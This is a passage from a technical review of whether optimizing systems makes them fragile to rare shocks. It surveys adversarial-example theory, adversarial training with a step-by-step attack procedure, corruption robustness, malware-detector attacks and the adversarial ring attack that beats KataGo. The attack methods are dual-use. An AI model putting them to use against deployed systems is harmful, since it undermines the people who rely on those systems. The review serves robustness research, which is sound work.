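The classifier that training produces depends on the objective. Tsipras and colleagues prove that, when the weak features are slightly stronger, a standard linear classifier trained to minimize its average loss is more than 99% accurate on ordinary inputs but less than 1% accurate under attack. Minimizing the loss under attack instead produces a classifier that relies on the first feature and is equally accurate in both situations.

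In this task, gaining the last few points of average accuracy means losing nearly all of the accuracy under attack. This is an absolute decline, as the causal claim requires. In the forest, the decline came from a shortage of resources, but here it occurs because the most informative evidence is also the easiest to manipulate. A classifier with unlimited data and computing power would therefore face the same choice. The result applies only to coordinated changes, since the optimized classifier beats the simple one under random noise of the same size.

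Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. As they let a linear classifier use more weakly informative pixels, its ordinary accuracy rose and its robustness fell.

### Rival explanations of adversarial examples

Researchers disagree about why real networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples. Much of the disagreement is about whether an equally accurate but more robust classifier exists for a given task. If none exists, the vulnerability comes from the data, and any sufficiently accurate system will be fragile however its developers built it. If one does exist, training has produced a fragile classifier when a more robust one was possible.

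Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that ordinary photographs contain patterns that people don't notice but that do predict the label, and that slight changes can reverse many of these patterns. To test this, they took CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, altered each picture slightly so that an ordinary network put it in a different class, and then labeled it with that wrong class. A person looking at the new training set would see, for example, a dog labeled as a cat. A network trained only on these pictures still classified 63.3% of normal test photographs correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. In a harder version, the visible content of each picture consistently pointed to the wrong answer, and the network still reached 43.7%. The slight changes must therefore have carried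 information that is useful for classifying normal photographs.

In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that kept only the features a robust network used. Standard training on this set produced a fairly robust network, so they conclude that the vulnerability doesn't stem from a specific training method. Optimization still contributes in their account, because a network trained only for accuracy learns any pattern in the data that helps, even one that a slight change to the input can reverse.

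*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), a reply to Ilyas and colleagues, describes their view as purely data-based. In later experiments, networks trained on the supposedly robust features remained highly fragile under stronger attacks, which suggests that the data is not the whole explanation. Ilyas and colleagues had already said that adversarial examples could have other causes too.

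Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, explain the vulnerability geometrically. In their model, the two classes are balls of radius 1 in a space with one dimension for each number in the input. The balls' centers are only 2ε apart, and the classifier cuts the space halfway between them. In two or three dimensions, the balls would overlap almost completely, and the classifier would often be wrong. In a very high-dimensional ball, however, nearly all points lie close to any given plane through the center. Nearly all points of each class are therefore about ε from the cut, on the correct side.

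With ε = 0.05 and n = 10,000, the formulas for evenly filled balls give an error rate of at most two in a million. A change of size 0.1 in the right direction flips almost any point. A random change of up to that size flips at most about three points in 100,000, because very little of it goes in that direction.

Sutton and colleagues found the same combination of robustness to random changes and vulnerability to attacks in trained networks. They trained 45 networks, each to distinguish two CIFAR-10 classes. For every picture that an attack could cause a network to misclassify, they tried 2,000 random changes at each of several sizes. Even random changes ten times as large as the successful attack mostly left the network's answer unchanged. Training on noisy pictures lowered accuracy considerably and did little to protect the networks against attacks.

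In this account, optimization doesn't cause the fragility. The proof involves no training, and the flat cut is the most accurate classifier possible without knowing more about the two classes. A less optimized cut would make more mistakes without being safer from attack. The account does support part of the profile claim, because it describes a system that withstands common disturbances and fails under very rare ones.

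Gao, Lu and colleagues object to explanations of this kind in *Feature Compression Is the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility* (2024, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026). They argue that every classifier, even the best possible one, tolerates random noise better than a deliberate attack, so this difference cannot explain why neural networks are so much more fragile than they need to be. They compare networks with an ideal classifier on the same data. In the simplest case, there are d examples, each a list of d random numbers with its own label. A classifier that picks the nearest known example can withstand any change smaller than about √(2d)/2, or 71 when d = 10,000. A network that outputs 1 for the right label and 0 for all others can be fooled by a change whose size stays constant as d grows.

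The authors attribute this to feature compression. To output 0 for every other example, the network has to ignore everything an example shares with them. That leaves it with a single direction out of d, so an attacker has to change only that one. The vulnerability comes from the network rather than the data. But the theorem assumes a network that already fits its examples perfectly. It doesn't show whether a less thoroughly trained network would be more robust, so it supports the causal claim only indirectly.

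The clearest evidence that training itself causes fragility comes from *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), which analyzes the training process step by step. The data form k clusters with centers at right angles to each other, and each cluster belongs to one of two classes. A two-layer network can classify them robustly by using a separate unit for each cluster. Li and colleagues prove that gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, instead produces a network in which each unit responds to an average of the clusters in a class. If d is the number of input dimensions, and leaving constants aside, an attack of size √(d/k) succeeds against the trained network, while the robust network withstands attacks of up to √d. With 100 clusters, the trained network fails under attacks a tenth of the size that the robust one can withstand.

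The same algorithm finds a robust solution when the labels identify the cluster instead of only the class. Gradient descent therefore produces a fragile network here because the task never requires it to tell the clusters apart. Experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 also showed averaging and an improvement from finer labels. However, the proof covers only a small network and artificial data. Every cluster in that data is equally common, so the network's fragility doesn't come from neglecting rare cases.

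The explanation closest to HOT is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions then cannot all be at right angles, so each feature slightly activates others. This interference does little harm when only a few features are active at a time, but an attacker can activate many of them slightly so that the interference adds up. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this on small networks that had to pass 100 features through 20 units. When they made the features rarer, the networks used more superposition and generally became more vulnerable. When they trained networks to resist attacks, superposition decreased.

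This setting has all the elements of the PLR model: limited space, an average to minimize, and a combination of events too rare to affect that average. Gorton and Lewis suggest that ordinary training minimizes the average interference and adversarial training the worst case, but they offer this as an intuition and do not derive it. If so, optimization would be a cause of fragility, along with limited width and sparse data. The evidence from real networks is more limited. In ResNet18, an image classifier, they could show only that the internal activity of robust versions was easier to break down into separate features, an indirect sign of less superposition. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) adds that correlations in the data influence how features share space, and so which attacks succeed. It presents interference as a complement to other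 explanations.

None of these accounts is generally accepted, and several could be true at once. Where optimization is to blame, the problem is mostly what developers optimize for, which is average accuracy on labels that specify only the right class. The accounts also deal almost entirely with attacks and leave open how training affects rare cases that arise by chance.

### Shared skills and growing budgets

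The PLR model gives a clearer prediction for rare cases that arise by chance, but it rests on two assumptions that do not hold for neural networks. The first is that events are independent, so protecting against one does not protect against another. The second is that the total budget is fixed.

Some theory of neural networks does come close to the PLR model. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) treats the dimensions of a network's internal space as a limited resource divided among features. Each feature can have anywhere from zero to one full dimension. At the optimum, a little more capacity would reduce the loss equally for every feature that has a fraction of a dimension, and the same condition holds in the PLR model.

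In the PLR model, every possible event gets some protection because the first bit of protection is extremely valuable, but in the model of Scherlis and colleagues that value is limited, and the least important features get nothing. For one setting of their equations, a feature above a certain threshold of importance gets a full dimension, a feature at half the threshold gets a third of one, and a feature at a quarter of the threshold or below gets none. Importance here means effect on the average loss, so a feature can get nothing because it is rare, even if it matters a great deal when it appears.

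But networks don't learn each case separately. A network that learns to recognize edges and fur from thousands of pictures of dogs can use the same skills on an animal it has seen only twice. Shared skills can change the best plan. In the three-event example with β = 1, suppose the designer can also spend part of the budget on a shared skill, and each unit spent on it protects against all three events, but half as well as a unit spent on a single event protects against that event. The best plan is then to spend half the budget on the shared skill and half on protection against A.

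| Event | Loss without sharing | Loss with sharing |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| B | 3.50 | 3.00 |
| C | 12.49 | 3.00 |

All three losses fall, and performance on the rarest event improves the most, even though the designer cares only about the average. Some of the trade-off remains. Spending the whole budget on the shared skill would give every event a loss of 1.0, so tuning for the average still triples the loss on C. Without sharing, tuning for the average made that loss six times as large.

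Sharing can also do harm. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) reviews research that reports that common knowledge can suppress a language model's recall of related but less common facts. The PLR model does not include this direct interference between a common case and a similar rare one.

The budget can also grow. *Predictable Confabulations* treats factual recall as depending on both a model's size and how often a topic occurs, and it cites an estimate that models can store about two bits of knowledge per weight. At that rate, a model with ten times as many weights can store ten times as much knowledge, so it could add rare facts without giving up common ones. This is like raising R in the PLR model, which improved outcomes for both common and rare events. Optimization pressure therefore includes both closer tuning of a fixed budget, which in this theory worsens outcomes for rare events,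 and added capacity, which improves them.

It is less clear how large models use the extra space. When features overlap little, the toy networks in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) leave out the rarest features, and their loss follows the total frequency of the omitted features, much as one would expect from the PLR model. When features overlap strongly, the average loss falls roughly in inverse proportion to the network's width, whatever the features' frequencies. Open-weight language models fit the second pattern fairly well, with a measured exponent of 0.91 where the theory predicts 1. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, cautions that this match doesn't identify the mechanism. The average loss also can't show whether the rarest features improved along with the rest.

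HOT's dependence on the design distribution carries over best despite these changes. A network trained to minimize an average loss is strongest where the training data were plentiful, and it performs worse if the training frequencies were wrong, even if it is very large. The objective also still matters, since a different loss or finer labels can produce a more robust network from the same kind of data. The power-law tail doesn't follow for networks trained on log loss. The trade-off between common and rare cases should be strongest when a network is too small for its task and the rare cases have little in common with the frequent ones. If the network has room to spare and the cases share skills, the theory allows for more training to help both.

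## Experiments that harden a system against one disturbance and test it on others

Carlson and Doyle showed that their model forest was fragile by planting it for one distribution of sparks and then changing the distribution. The closest equivalent for a neural network is to harden it against one kind of disturbance through training and then test it on others. Researchers usually run such experiments to see how far a defence extends, but the results are also relevant to HOT.

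A hardened network's low score on other kinds of disturbance shows only that its protection is specialized. To show that hardening made the network more fragile, an experiment must find that it does worse on those disturbances than an ordinary network. The experiment can't detect this harm if the ordinary network already gets 0% right, as often happens under strong attacks, because the hardened network can't score lower.

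### Adversarial training

Where ordinary training minimizes the average penalty, adversarial training minimizes the average of the worst penalties that an attacker could cause:

min over w of (1/n) × Σ [max over δᵢ in S of ℓ(xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ; w)]

Here δᵢ is the attacker's change to example i, and S is the set of changes the attacker may make. A common choice of S lets each pixel change by at most ε, for example 4 steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255.

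Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) describes the standard procedure, which treats each training picture as follows:

1. With the weights fixed, work out for each pixel whether a higher or a lower value would increase the penalty.
2. Move every pixel a small step in the harmful direction.
3. Bring any pixel that has moved further than ε back to the limit.
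4. Repeat the first three steps, typically ten times.
5. Adjust the weights to reduce the penalty on the altered picture.

The first four steps approximate the maximum, and the fifth is an ordinary training step. The attack must be restarted each time a picture is used, because the weights have changed since the last time. With ten rounds of attack, training takes about ten times as much computation.

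This objective gives extra weight to bad outcomes, as the risk-averse forester of Newman and colleagues does, but it counts only the outcomes that changes in S can produce. If S contains only small pixel changes, a rotated picture doesn't affect training, so the choice of S determines which shocks count as expected.

A simpler kind of hardening, Gaussian data augmentation, adds random noise to the training pictures and minimizes the average penalty as usual.

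### Noise, fog and contrast

The best-known evidence that hardening can do harm comes from *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019). Yin and colleagues were following up a trade-off that Ford and colleagues had noticed earlier that year. They tested networks on CIFAR-10-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption to the CIFAR-10 test photographs, each at five levels of severity. The table gives the accuracy of four networks on some of these corruptions. The last network was trained with AutoAugment, which alters the training pictures in many different ways.

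| Test pictures | Ordinary | Trained on noise | Trained on attacks | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96% | 94% | 87% | 97% |
| Shot noise | 68% | 92% | 83% | 78% |
| Glass blur | 57% | 80% | 80% | 76% |
| Pixelation | 73% | 90% | 85% | 71% |
| Fog | 90% | 72% | 73% | 95% |
| Contrast change | 82% | 57% | 77% | 95% |
| Average of all 15 corruptions | 77% | 83% | 81% | 86% |

Compared with the ordinary network, training on noise nearly tripled the error rate in fog, from 10% to 28%, and more than doubled it for contrast changes. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, training on noise also lowered accuracy in fog, from 57% to 47%, while raising accuracy under Gaussian noise from 45% to 70%.

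Whether hardening helped overall depends on how one averages the results. Training on attacks raised mean accuracy across the corruptions from 77% to 81%. However, the hardened network's error rate on each corruption, divided by the ordinary network's, averages 1.08, which is slightly worse than the 1.00 that would indicate no change. This second measure gives more weight to corruptions that the ordinary network already handled well.

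Yin and colleagues explain these results by the frequencies of the waves that add up to make a picture. Low frequencies are broad changes in brightness, such as a sky that darkens toward one side, and high frequencies are fine detail that changes from pixel to pixel. Natural photographs consist mostly of low frequencies. Random noise is spread evenly over all frequencies, so it adds a lot of fine detail. Many kinds of blur also mainly affect fine detail, while fog and contrast changes mostly alter the broad patterns. A network trained on noisy pictures may therefore learn to ignore fine detail and depend more on broad patterns, which fog disrupts.

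Several tests supported this. When Yin and colleagues added a single wave pattern to each picture, the ordinary network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. The two hardened networks were much less sensitive to high frequencies and somewhat more sensitive to the lowest. When the added noise contained only the very lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as either hardened one. Yin and colleagues also trained a network, without noise, using a filter that removed fine detail from its input. It showed a similar trade-off, with accuracy rising from 57% to 88% on glass blur and falling from 82% to 69% on contrast changes.

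The gains at some frequencies and losses at others resemble the tradeoff in Bode's integral, but no theorem requires that tradeoff here. Bode's integral applies to linear feedback systems, whereas an image classifier is nonlinear and has no feedback loop. Yin and colleagues also derive no fixed quantity that would force a gain at one frequency to produce a loss at another.

Frequency also doesn't explain everything. In one test, training a network on random noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog made it more resistant to low-frequency patterns, as intended, but reduced its accuracy in the heaviest fog from 74% to 46%. The researchers suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones, because photographs carry most of their content in the low ones.

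The AutoAugment results are the strongest reason to doubt that the trade-off is unavoidable. AutoAugment is a mixture of image transformations that its developers tuned for accuracy on unaltered pictures. Yin and colleagues removed the brightness and contrast transformations because the test included those corruptions. A network trained with the remaining transformations still did better than the ordinary one on unaltered pictures and on all 15 corruptions except pixelation. It remained weaker than the ordinary network at some individual frequencies, so the trade-off shrank but did not disappear.

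In another experiment, reported in the paper's appendix, the researchers trained networks on all but one of the corruptions and tested them on the one left out. In 12 of 13 cases, the network did better on that corruption than an ordinary network did. Some of the omitted corruptions closely resembled ones in the training set, as speckle noise resembles shot noise, so the test was easier than a truly unforeseen shock would be. Still, the result fits the earlier example of shared skills.

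The losses in fog and contrast show that optimizing a network for one disturbance can make it perform worse under another. They don't show that further ordinary optimization has this effect, because the hardened and ordinary networks differ in what developers optimized them for, not how much.

### Conflicts between attacks

The disturbances in CIFAR-10-C are accidental. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) asked whether a network can resist several kinds of deliberate attack at once.

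They began with the task of Tsipras and colleagues, which has one reliable feature and thousands of weak ones. An attacker can change all the weak features slightly or change one feature a lot. With the same numbers as before, two simple classifiers are each vulnerable to the attack that the other withstands.

| Classifier | Accuracy without attack | 0.06 on every weak feature | A total change of 2, placed anywhere |
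|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the weak features | 99.9% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| First feature only | 95% | 95% | 0% |

A change of 2 turns the first feature from +1 into −1, but it hardly affects a sum that is typically around 300. Tramèr and Boneh prove that any classifier in this task has an error rate of at least 50% when averaged over the two attacks, which is no better than giving the same answer every time. Ordinary training produces a classifier close to the sum, so hardening that classifier against the spread-out attack creates a severe weakness to the concentrated one. This is the harm that the causal claim describes, but it occurs in an artificial task where the only options are to rely on the first feature or the sum.

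Their experiments with real pictures were less extreme. On CIFAR-10, a network hardened against small changes to every pixel was right 71.0% of the time under that attack, but only 16.4% of the time when the attacker could choose, for each picture, between that attack and a more concentrated one. Hardening against the concentrated attack carried over much better, with 53.4% accuracy under the spread-out one. A network trained on both reached 61.1% when the attacker could choose. A network that matched each specialist against its own attack might have reached 66.2%, so the conflict between the two kinds of hardening lowered accuracy by about five percentage points.

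The experiment shows specialization and some conflict, but it could not have revealed any harm from hardening, because an ordinary network already scored 0% under both attacks.

The conflict also doesn't seem to come from too little capacity, as it would in the PLR model. The networks trained on both attacks classified all the training pictures correctly and fell short only on new ones. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that such networks may be memorizing pictures because they can't find features that resist both attacks.

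Two further results show how narrow the protection can be. In one, the attacker combined a weaker pixel change with a smaller rotation and shift, instead of using either at full strength. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 65.7% to 56.0%, although the network had trained on both types of change. In the other, a network trained against three attacks on handwritten digits seemed to resist all of them, but its accuracy fell to about 52% under attacks that use only the network's answers. The network had learned to make the penalty almost flat around each picture, so Step 1 of the procedure above finds no harmful direction to follow, even though harmful changes exist.

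The strength of an attack matters as well as its type. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained networks against pixel changes of different sizes and tested each network at every size. The table shows some of their results on CIFAR-10, with sizes measured in brightness steps out of 255.

| Training | No attack | Size 1 | Size 2 | Size 4 | Size 8 |
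|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.1% | 57.9% | 8.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Attacks of size 2 | 91.1% | 85.8% | 79.3% | 61.4% | 28.7% |
| Attacks of size 8 | 84.1% | 80.3% | 75.8% | 65.7% | 43.1% |
| One adjustable network | 93.9% | 87.5% | 80.5% | 66.4% | 45.2% |

Each network tends to do best near the attack strength it was trained on. But both hardened networks beat the ordinary one at every strength of attack and do worse only on unaltered pictures. Hardening therefore reduced performance in the common case and improved it in the rare one, as a risk-averse design does.

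The adjustable network in the last row takes the strength of the attack as an additional input and adjusts its internal processing to match. On CIFAR-10 it does at least as well as the specialists at nearly every strength. Hou and Liu say that it "matches or surpasses" a full set of specialized networks, but that isn't true of all their results. On Tiny-ImageNet, with a larger network and the strongest attack, it reached 21.8%, compared with 39.6% for the specialist.

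The adjustable network also has to be told how strong the attack is, which a defender usually doesn't know. Even when set permanently to the highest strength, it did better on CIFAR-10 than the specialist for that strength, scoring 87.4% on unaltered pictures and 45.2% under the strongest attack. So part of the apparently unavoidable conflict between strengths comes from how the network is designed and trained.

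### Wider tests and a malware detector

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* reports more favourable results. It covers 23 kinds of disturbance, of which 12 are deliberate attacks and 11 are common corruptions such as snow, blur and compression. The study took 40 networks that others had already trained, hardened them in several ways on six small image collections, and measured accuracy 7,200 times. All the hardening used a single type of attack, which makes small changes to every pixel.

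On two of the six collections, the best networks were more than 80% accurate on unaltered pictures, on the common corruptions and under each of three types of attack. The hardening did not include two of those attack types. These results are much better than Tramèr and Boneh's, although the pictures and attack sizes differ too much for a direct comparison. The best network overall was large and had already learned from a big collection of labeled photographs, which fits the idea that a larger budget and shared skills can weaken the trade-off.

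The study also reports that accuracies under different disturbances are strongly related across networks, with an average correlation of 0.80 overall and 0.85 for the large networks. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the average ignores the sign of each correlation, so a strict trade-off, in which networks that do well in one test do badly in another, would also give a high number. And every network in the study was hardened, so the results can't show whether hardening made any of them worse than an ordinary network.

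Results from computer security were less encouraging. Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, studied a program that detects malicious software and updates itself every month as new kinds appear. They tested it with two attacks. In the first, an attacker who knows fully how the detector works alters the numbers it receives. In the second, an attacker who knows only the detector's scores alters the malicious program while keeping it functional.

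Without hardening, the first attack always succeeded and the second succeeded 13% of the time. Hardening a detector against the same attack it was tested on reduced these rates to as little as 3.2% for the first attack and about 3% for the second. The first attack still succeeded every time after hardening against the second. At two of the three alarm thresholds tested, nearly all the detectors hardened against the first attack did about as badly against the second as the unhardened detector, or worse.

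Only the second comparison could have revealed harm, because the ordinary detector already failed completely against the first attack. The second comparison shows a hint of harm but no consistent effect. Some samples were also small, with as few as 54 malicious programs in one month at the strictest threshold.

Hardening did clearer harm to the detection of unaltered malware. The most thorough hardening against the second attack, which also trained the detector on altered versions of older malware, lowered the detection rate for unaltered malware by 32–44%. The detector trained only on altered versions of recent malware was nearly as well protected from the attack, and this rate fell by at most 4%. Li, Akil and Bertino conclude that robustness depends on the threat as well as the model.

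### KataGo and the cyclic attack

Go is a board game in which two players place stones on a grid to surround territory and capture enemy groups by enclosing them. KataGo, a program far stronger than any human player, learned the game mainly by playing against itself. It chooses each move by using a neural network and searching through possible future moves, and more search makes it stronger.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary program solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's network to predict replies but had no access to the weights. The first adversary got KataGo, which was playing without search, to pass too early and lose on points. After Wang and colleagues added a rule to prevent this, they trained another adversary, which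 exploited a different weakness.

The new adversary lures KataGo into building a ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often doesn't fall until one move before the capture. With a search of 4,096 positions per move, which is more than enough for superhuman play, KataGo lost 97.3% of 1,000 games. With 10 million positions per move, it still lost 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

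The adversarial program that beats KataGo is a poor Go player, and even amateurs beat it. A human expert who studied its games learned its method and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. This supports unusually well the claim that heavily optimized systems are robust to expected shocks but fragile to rare ones. KataGo is superhuman in the positions that normal play produces but fails in a rare kind of position that an amateur can handle, so the difficulty of the position can't explain the failure.

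It is harder to tell whether long training caused the weakness. An adversary that beat the latest version of KataGo also did well against a version from about a quarter of the way through training, but not against an even earlier one. An adversary trained against that earliest version of the three did not do well against the later two. Each stage seems to have had its own weaknesses, but these results don't show whether KataGo became more fragile overall.

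In December 2022, KataGo's developer began to harden the program by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions based on the attack. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the hardened KataGo, which brought the adversary's win rate back up to 47%.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested defences more systematically in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* They expected Go AIs to be easier to defend than image classifiers or language models, whose safeguards also fail against inputs designed to defeat them. A Go player can make only legal moves, and the weakness was already known. Strong play against one opponent also doesn't inherently conflict with strong play against another. A perfect player would have no weakness to exploit, so Go doesn't force the kind of trade-off that Tsipras and colleagues built into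 their task.

The table shows how often adversaries trained against each version beat it when it searched 4,096 positions per move.

| Version of KataGo | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| June 2022, before hardening | 97% |
| May 2023, after 5 months of hardening | 47% |
| December 2023, after a year | 65% |
| May 2024, after 1.4 years | 75% |
| Separate version after nine rounds of attack and defence | 59% |

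All the hardened versions of KataGo lost less often than the original. The rise from 47% to 75% doesn't mean that hardening made KataGo weaker, because the adversaries differed in their training and starting points.

The defences added by KataGo's developer worked well against known attacks. One adversary had won 65% of its games, but after he added positions from those games to KataGo's training data, it won only 3% against the May 2024 version. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, which won 75% of games against that version by using a larger, more oblong ring of stones. This adversary still won 56% when KataGo's search was increased to 65,536 positions.

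The last row of the table comes from a nine-round experiment by Tseng and colleagues. In each round, they trained KataGo against the current adversary and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. KataGo learned to beat each adversary it had trained against, usually in more than 95% of games once it had enough search. The final adversary could still beat it with a variant of the ring. A separate adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defender, won 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move but only 4% when it searched 4,096, so the defence provided some protection.

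People find these variants of the attack similar and about equally easy to stop, but KataGo had to learn to stop them almost one by one. In the terms of the earlier example, it gained protection against single events without the shared skill that would have covered all of them.

Tseng and colleagues also replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up from small local patterns, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The new version lost 78% of games to a ring attack even when it searched 65,536 positions per move, so the architecture is an unlikely cause. They suspect self-play, because a program that plays only against a copy of itself may seldom explore such positions. The weakness would then come from the design distribution, but the experiments did not test this explanation directly.

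One adversary found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and then cannot recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. The adversary won 91% of games against the December 2023 version searching 512 positions per move. KataGo's developer found that older networks misjudged the same positions, which suggests that hardening did not create the weakness.

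The clearest decline was in normal play. After the nine rounds, in which 18% of the training games were against adversaries, the hardened KataGo lost 66% of its ordinary games against the version it started from. The official program used adversarial positions in at most a few tenths of a percent of its training games and kept getting stronger. Heavy hardening therefore seems to have weakened KataGo in common positions, the reverse of the tradeoff HOT describes.

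## Experiments that vary how hard a system is optimized, and for what

The hardening experiments mostly changed what developers optimized a system for. To test the causal claim, experiments also have to vary how hard developers optimize the system, then measure how well it handles unfamiliar cases. The largest experiments of this kind, on thousands of image classifiers, mostly count against the claim.

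### Ordinary and shifted accuracy

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 networks that classify ImageNet photographs, 78 of which had no special training for robustness. It compared each network's accuracy on the usual test pictures with its accuracy on pictures from other sources. These included ImageNetV2, which came from an attempt to repeat the original collection procedure, and ObjectNet, which shows objects in a variety of scenes.

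All 78 ordinary networks did worse on ImageNetV2 than on the original test, although people do about equally well on both. But the networks that did best on the original test also did best on ImageNetV2, and on suitably scaled axes a straight line fits the two sets of scores almost perfectly (r² = 1.00). The fit is nearly as good for ObjectNet (0.95) and looser for one set of video frames (0.83).

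A network may do well on unfamiliar pictures only because it is better overall. Taori and colleagues give an example in which network A is right on 80% of ordinary pictures and 75% of shifted ones, and network B on 90% and 76%. B does better on both, but A loses less from the shift. To separate the two effects, they define effective robustness:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ and acc₂ are the accuracies of network f on ordinary and shifted pictures, and β(x) is the accuracy on shifted pictures that the line predicts for a network with accuracy x on ordinary ones. A network on the line has an effective robustness of zero.

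The causal claim is about acc₂, not effective robustness, so it would hold only if the line sloped downward. Adversarially trained networks show how the two measures can differ. On one test with video frames, their effective robustness averaged 6.7 percentage points, yet those built on ResNet-50, a common design, were right 8.5 points less often than their ordinary counterparts.

Few of the deliberate attempts to make networks robust helped with natural shifts. A network's effective robustness to artificial corruptions was only weakly correlated with its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (0.24), and robustness to attacks was almost uncorrelated with it (−0.05). *A Guide to Robust Generalization* cites later work that found a much stronger link when the tests covered a broad range of artificial disturbances. Only training on more diverse data helped on several natural shifts, and it did not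 always work. A network trained on a billion Instagram images gained 1.5 points of effective robustness on ImageNetV2, while one trained on 300 million images from a Google collection lost 0.23.

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) extended the comparison to more than 3,000 trained models and several other tasks. The table shows how well a straight line fits some of its results.

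| Training data | Shifted test | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A repeat of the collection | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same test pictures in artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Computer-drawn objects | New lighting and textures | 39 | 0.975 |
| Wildlife photographs, pretrained models | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
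| Wildlife photographs, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

They also tested networks after every pass through the training data, which gives the comparison between stages of one system that testing the causal claim requires. As training continued, the networks moved up the same line (R² = 0.99), so their errors on shifted pictures fell along with their errors on ordinary pictures. Changing the networks' size or training them on anywhere from 1% to 80% of the data also moved them along the line. This is outcome A from the table in the introduction, but the causal claim requires outcome B.

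Miller and colleagues offer a simple model that produces such lines. There are two classes with opposite means, and random noise of standard deviation σ surrounds each mean. The shift multiplies the means by α, moves them in a random direction and multiplies the noise by γ. For a linear classifier that has no connection with that direction,

Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy)

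The function Φ⁻¹ converts an accuracy into a distance from the decision boundary, in standard deviations. The approximation improves with more input dimensions. The simulation used α/γ = 0.7, which implies the following error rates.

| Ordinary errors | Shifted errors | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 15.9% | 24.2% | 1.5 |
| 2.3% | 8.1% | 3.6 |
| 0.13% | 1.8% | 13 |

The best classifier has the highest ratio but still makes the fewest errors after the shift, as in outcome A.

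The model assumes that the shift is independent of the classifier. An attacker who knows the classifier can choose the most harmful direction, as with the thousands of weak clues in Tsipras and colleagues' task. The line then no longer holds, so these results provide little evidence of robustness to attacks.

The experiments are more reassuring about mistakes that arise by chance, even stubborn ones. One of the test sets in Taori and colleagues, ImageNet-A, contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. Networks less accurate than ResNet-50 did little better than guessing on it. Among more accurate networks, each additional percentage point of accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures came with a gain of at least eight points on ImageNet-A.

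### Where the pattern breaks

Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. The clearest is Camelyon17, a collection of tissue slides that networks check for tumours. Among networks that were right on 95% of slides from familiar hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Another exception is random noise on CIFAR-10 pictures, where R² was only 0.44. It rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same statistical structure as the pictures. In both exceptions, ordinary accuracy predicted shifted accuracy poorly, but this doesn't show that improving one damages the other.

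Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, did find that gains in ordinary accuracy can come with losses on shifted data. They took ten networks trained on Camelyon17, a dataset from several hospitals, froze everything except the last layer, and retrained that layer for one to ten passes through the data. As the number of passes varied, accuracy at the new hospital tended to fall when accuracy at the familiar ones rose. The changes in ordinary accuracy were tiny, but the pattern appeared for nearly all ten networks. They also found inverse patterns in four of five other datasets. On two of these, ordinary accuracy and accuracy on shifted data clearly peaked at different stages of training.

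Their explanation is that the network relies on a clue that helps in training but misleads it afterwards. Suppose one kind of object usually appears against one background in the training pictures and against a different background in use. A network that relies on the background will be more accurate on pictures like those it was trained on and less accurate when the backgrounds shift. Training on the average loss encourages this reliance.

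Teney and colleagues think earlier studies missed the reversal because they mostly compared finished networks. When they plotted only the networks trained for ten passes together, the reversal disappeared from their own results. But Miller and colleagues tested networks after every pass on several collections and still found rising lines, so the kind of shift must matter too.

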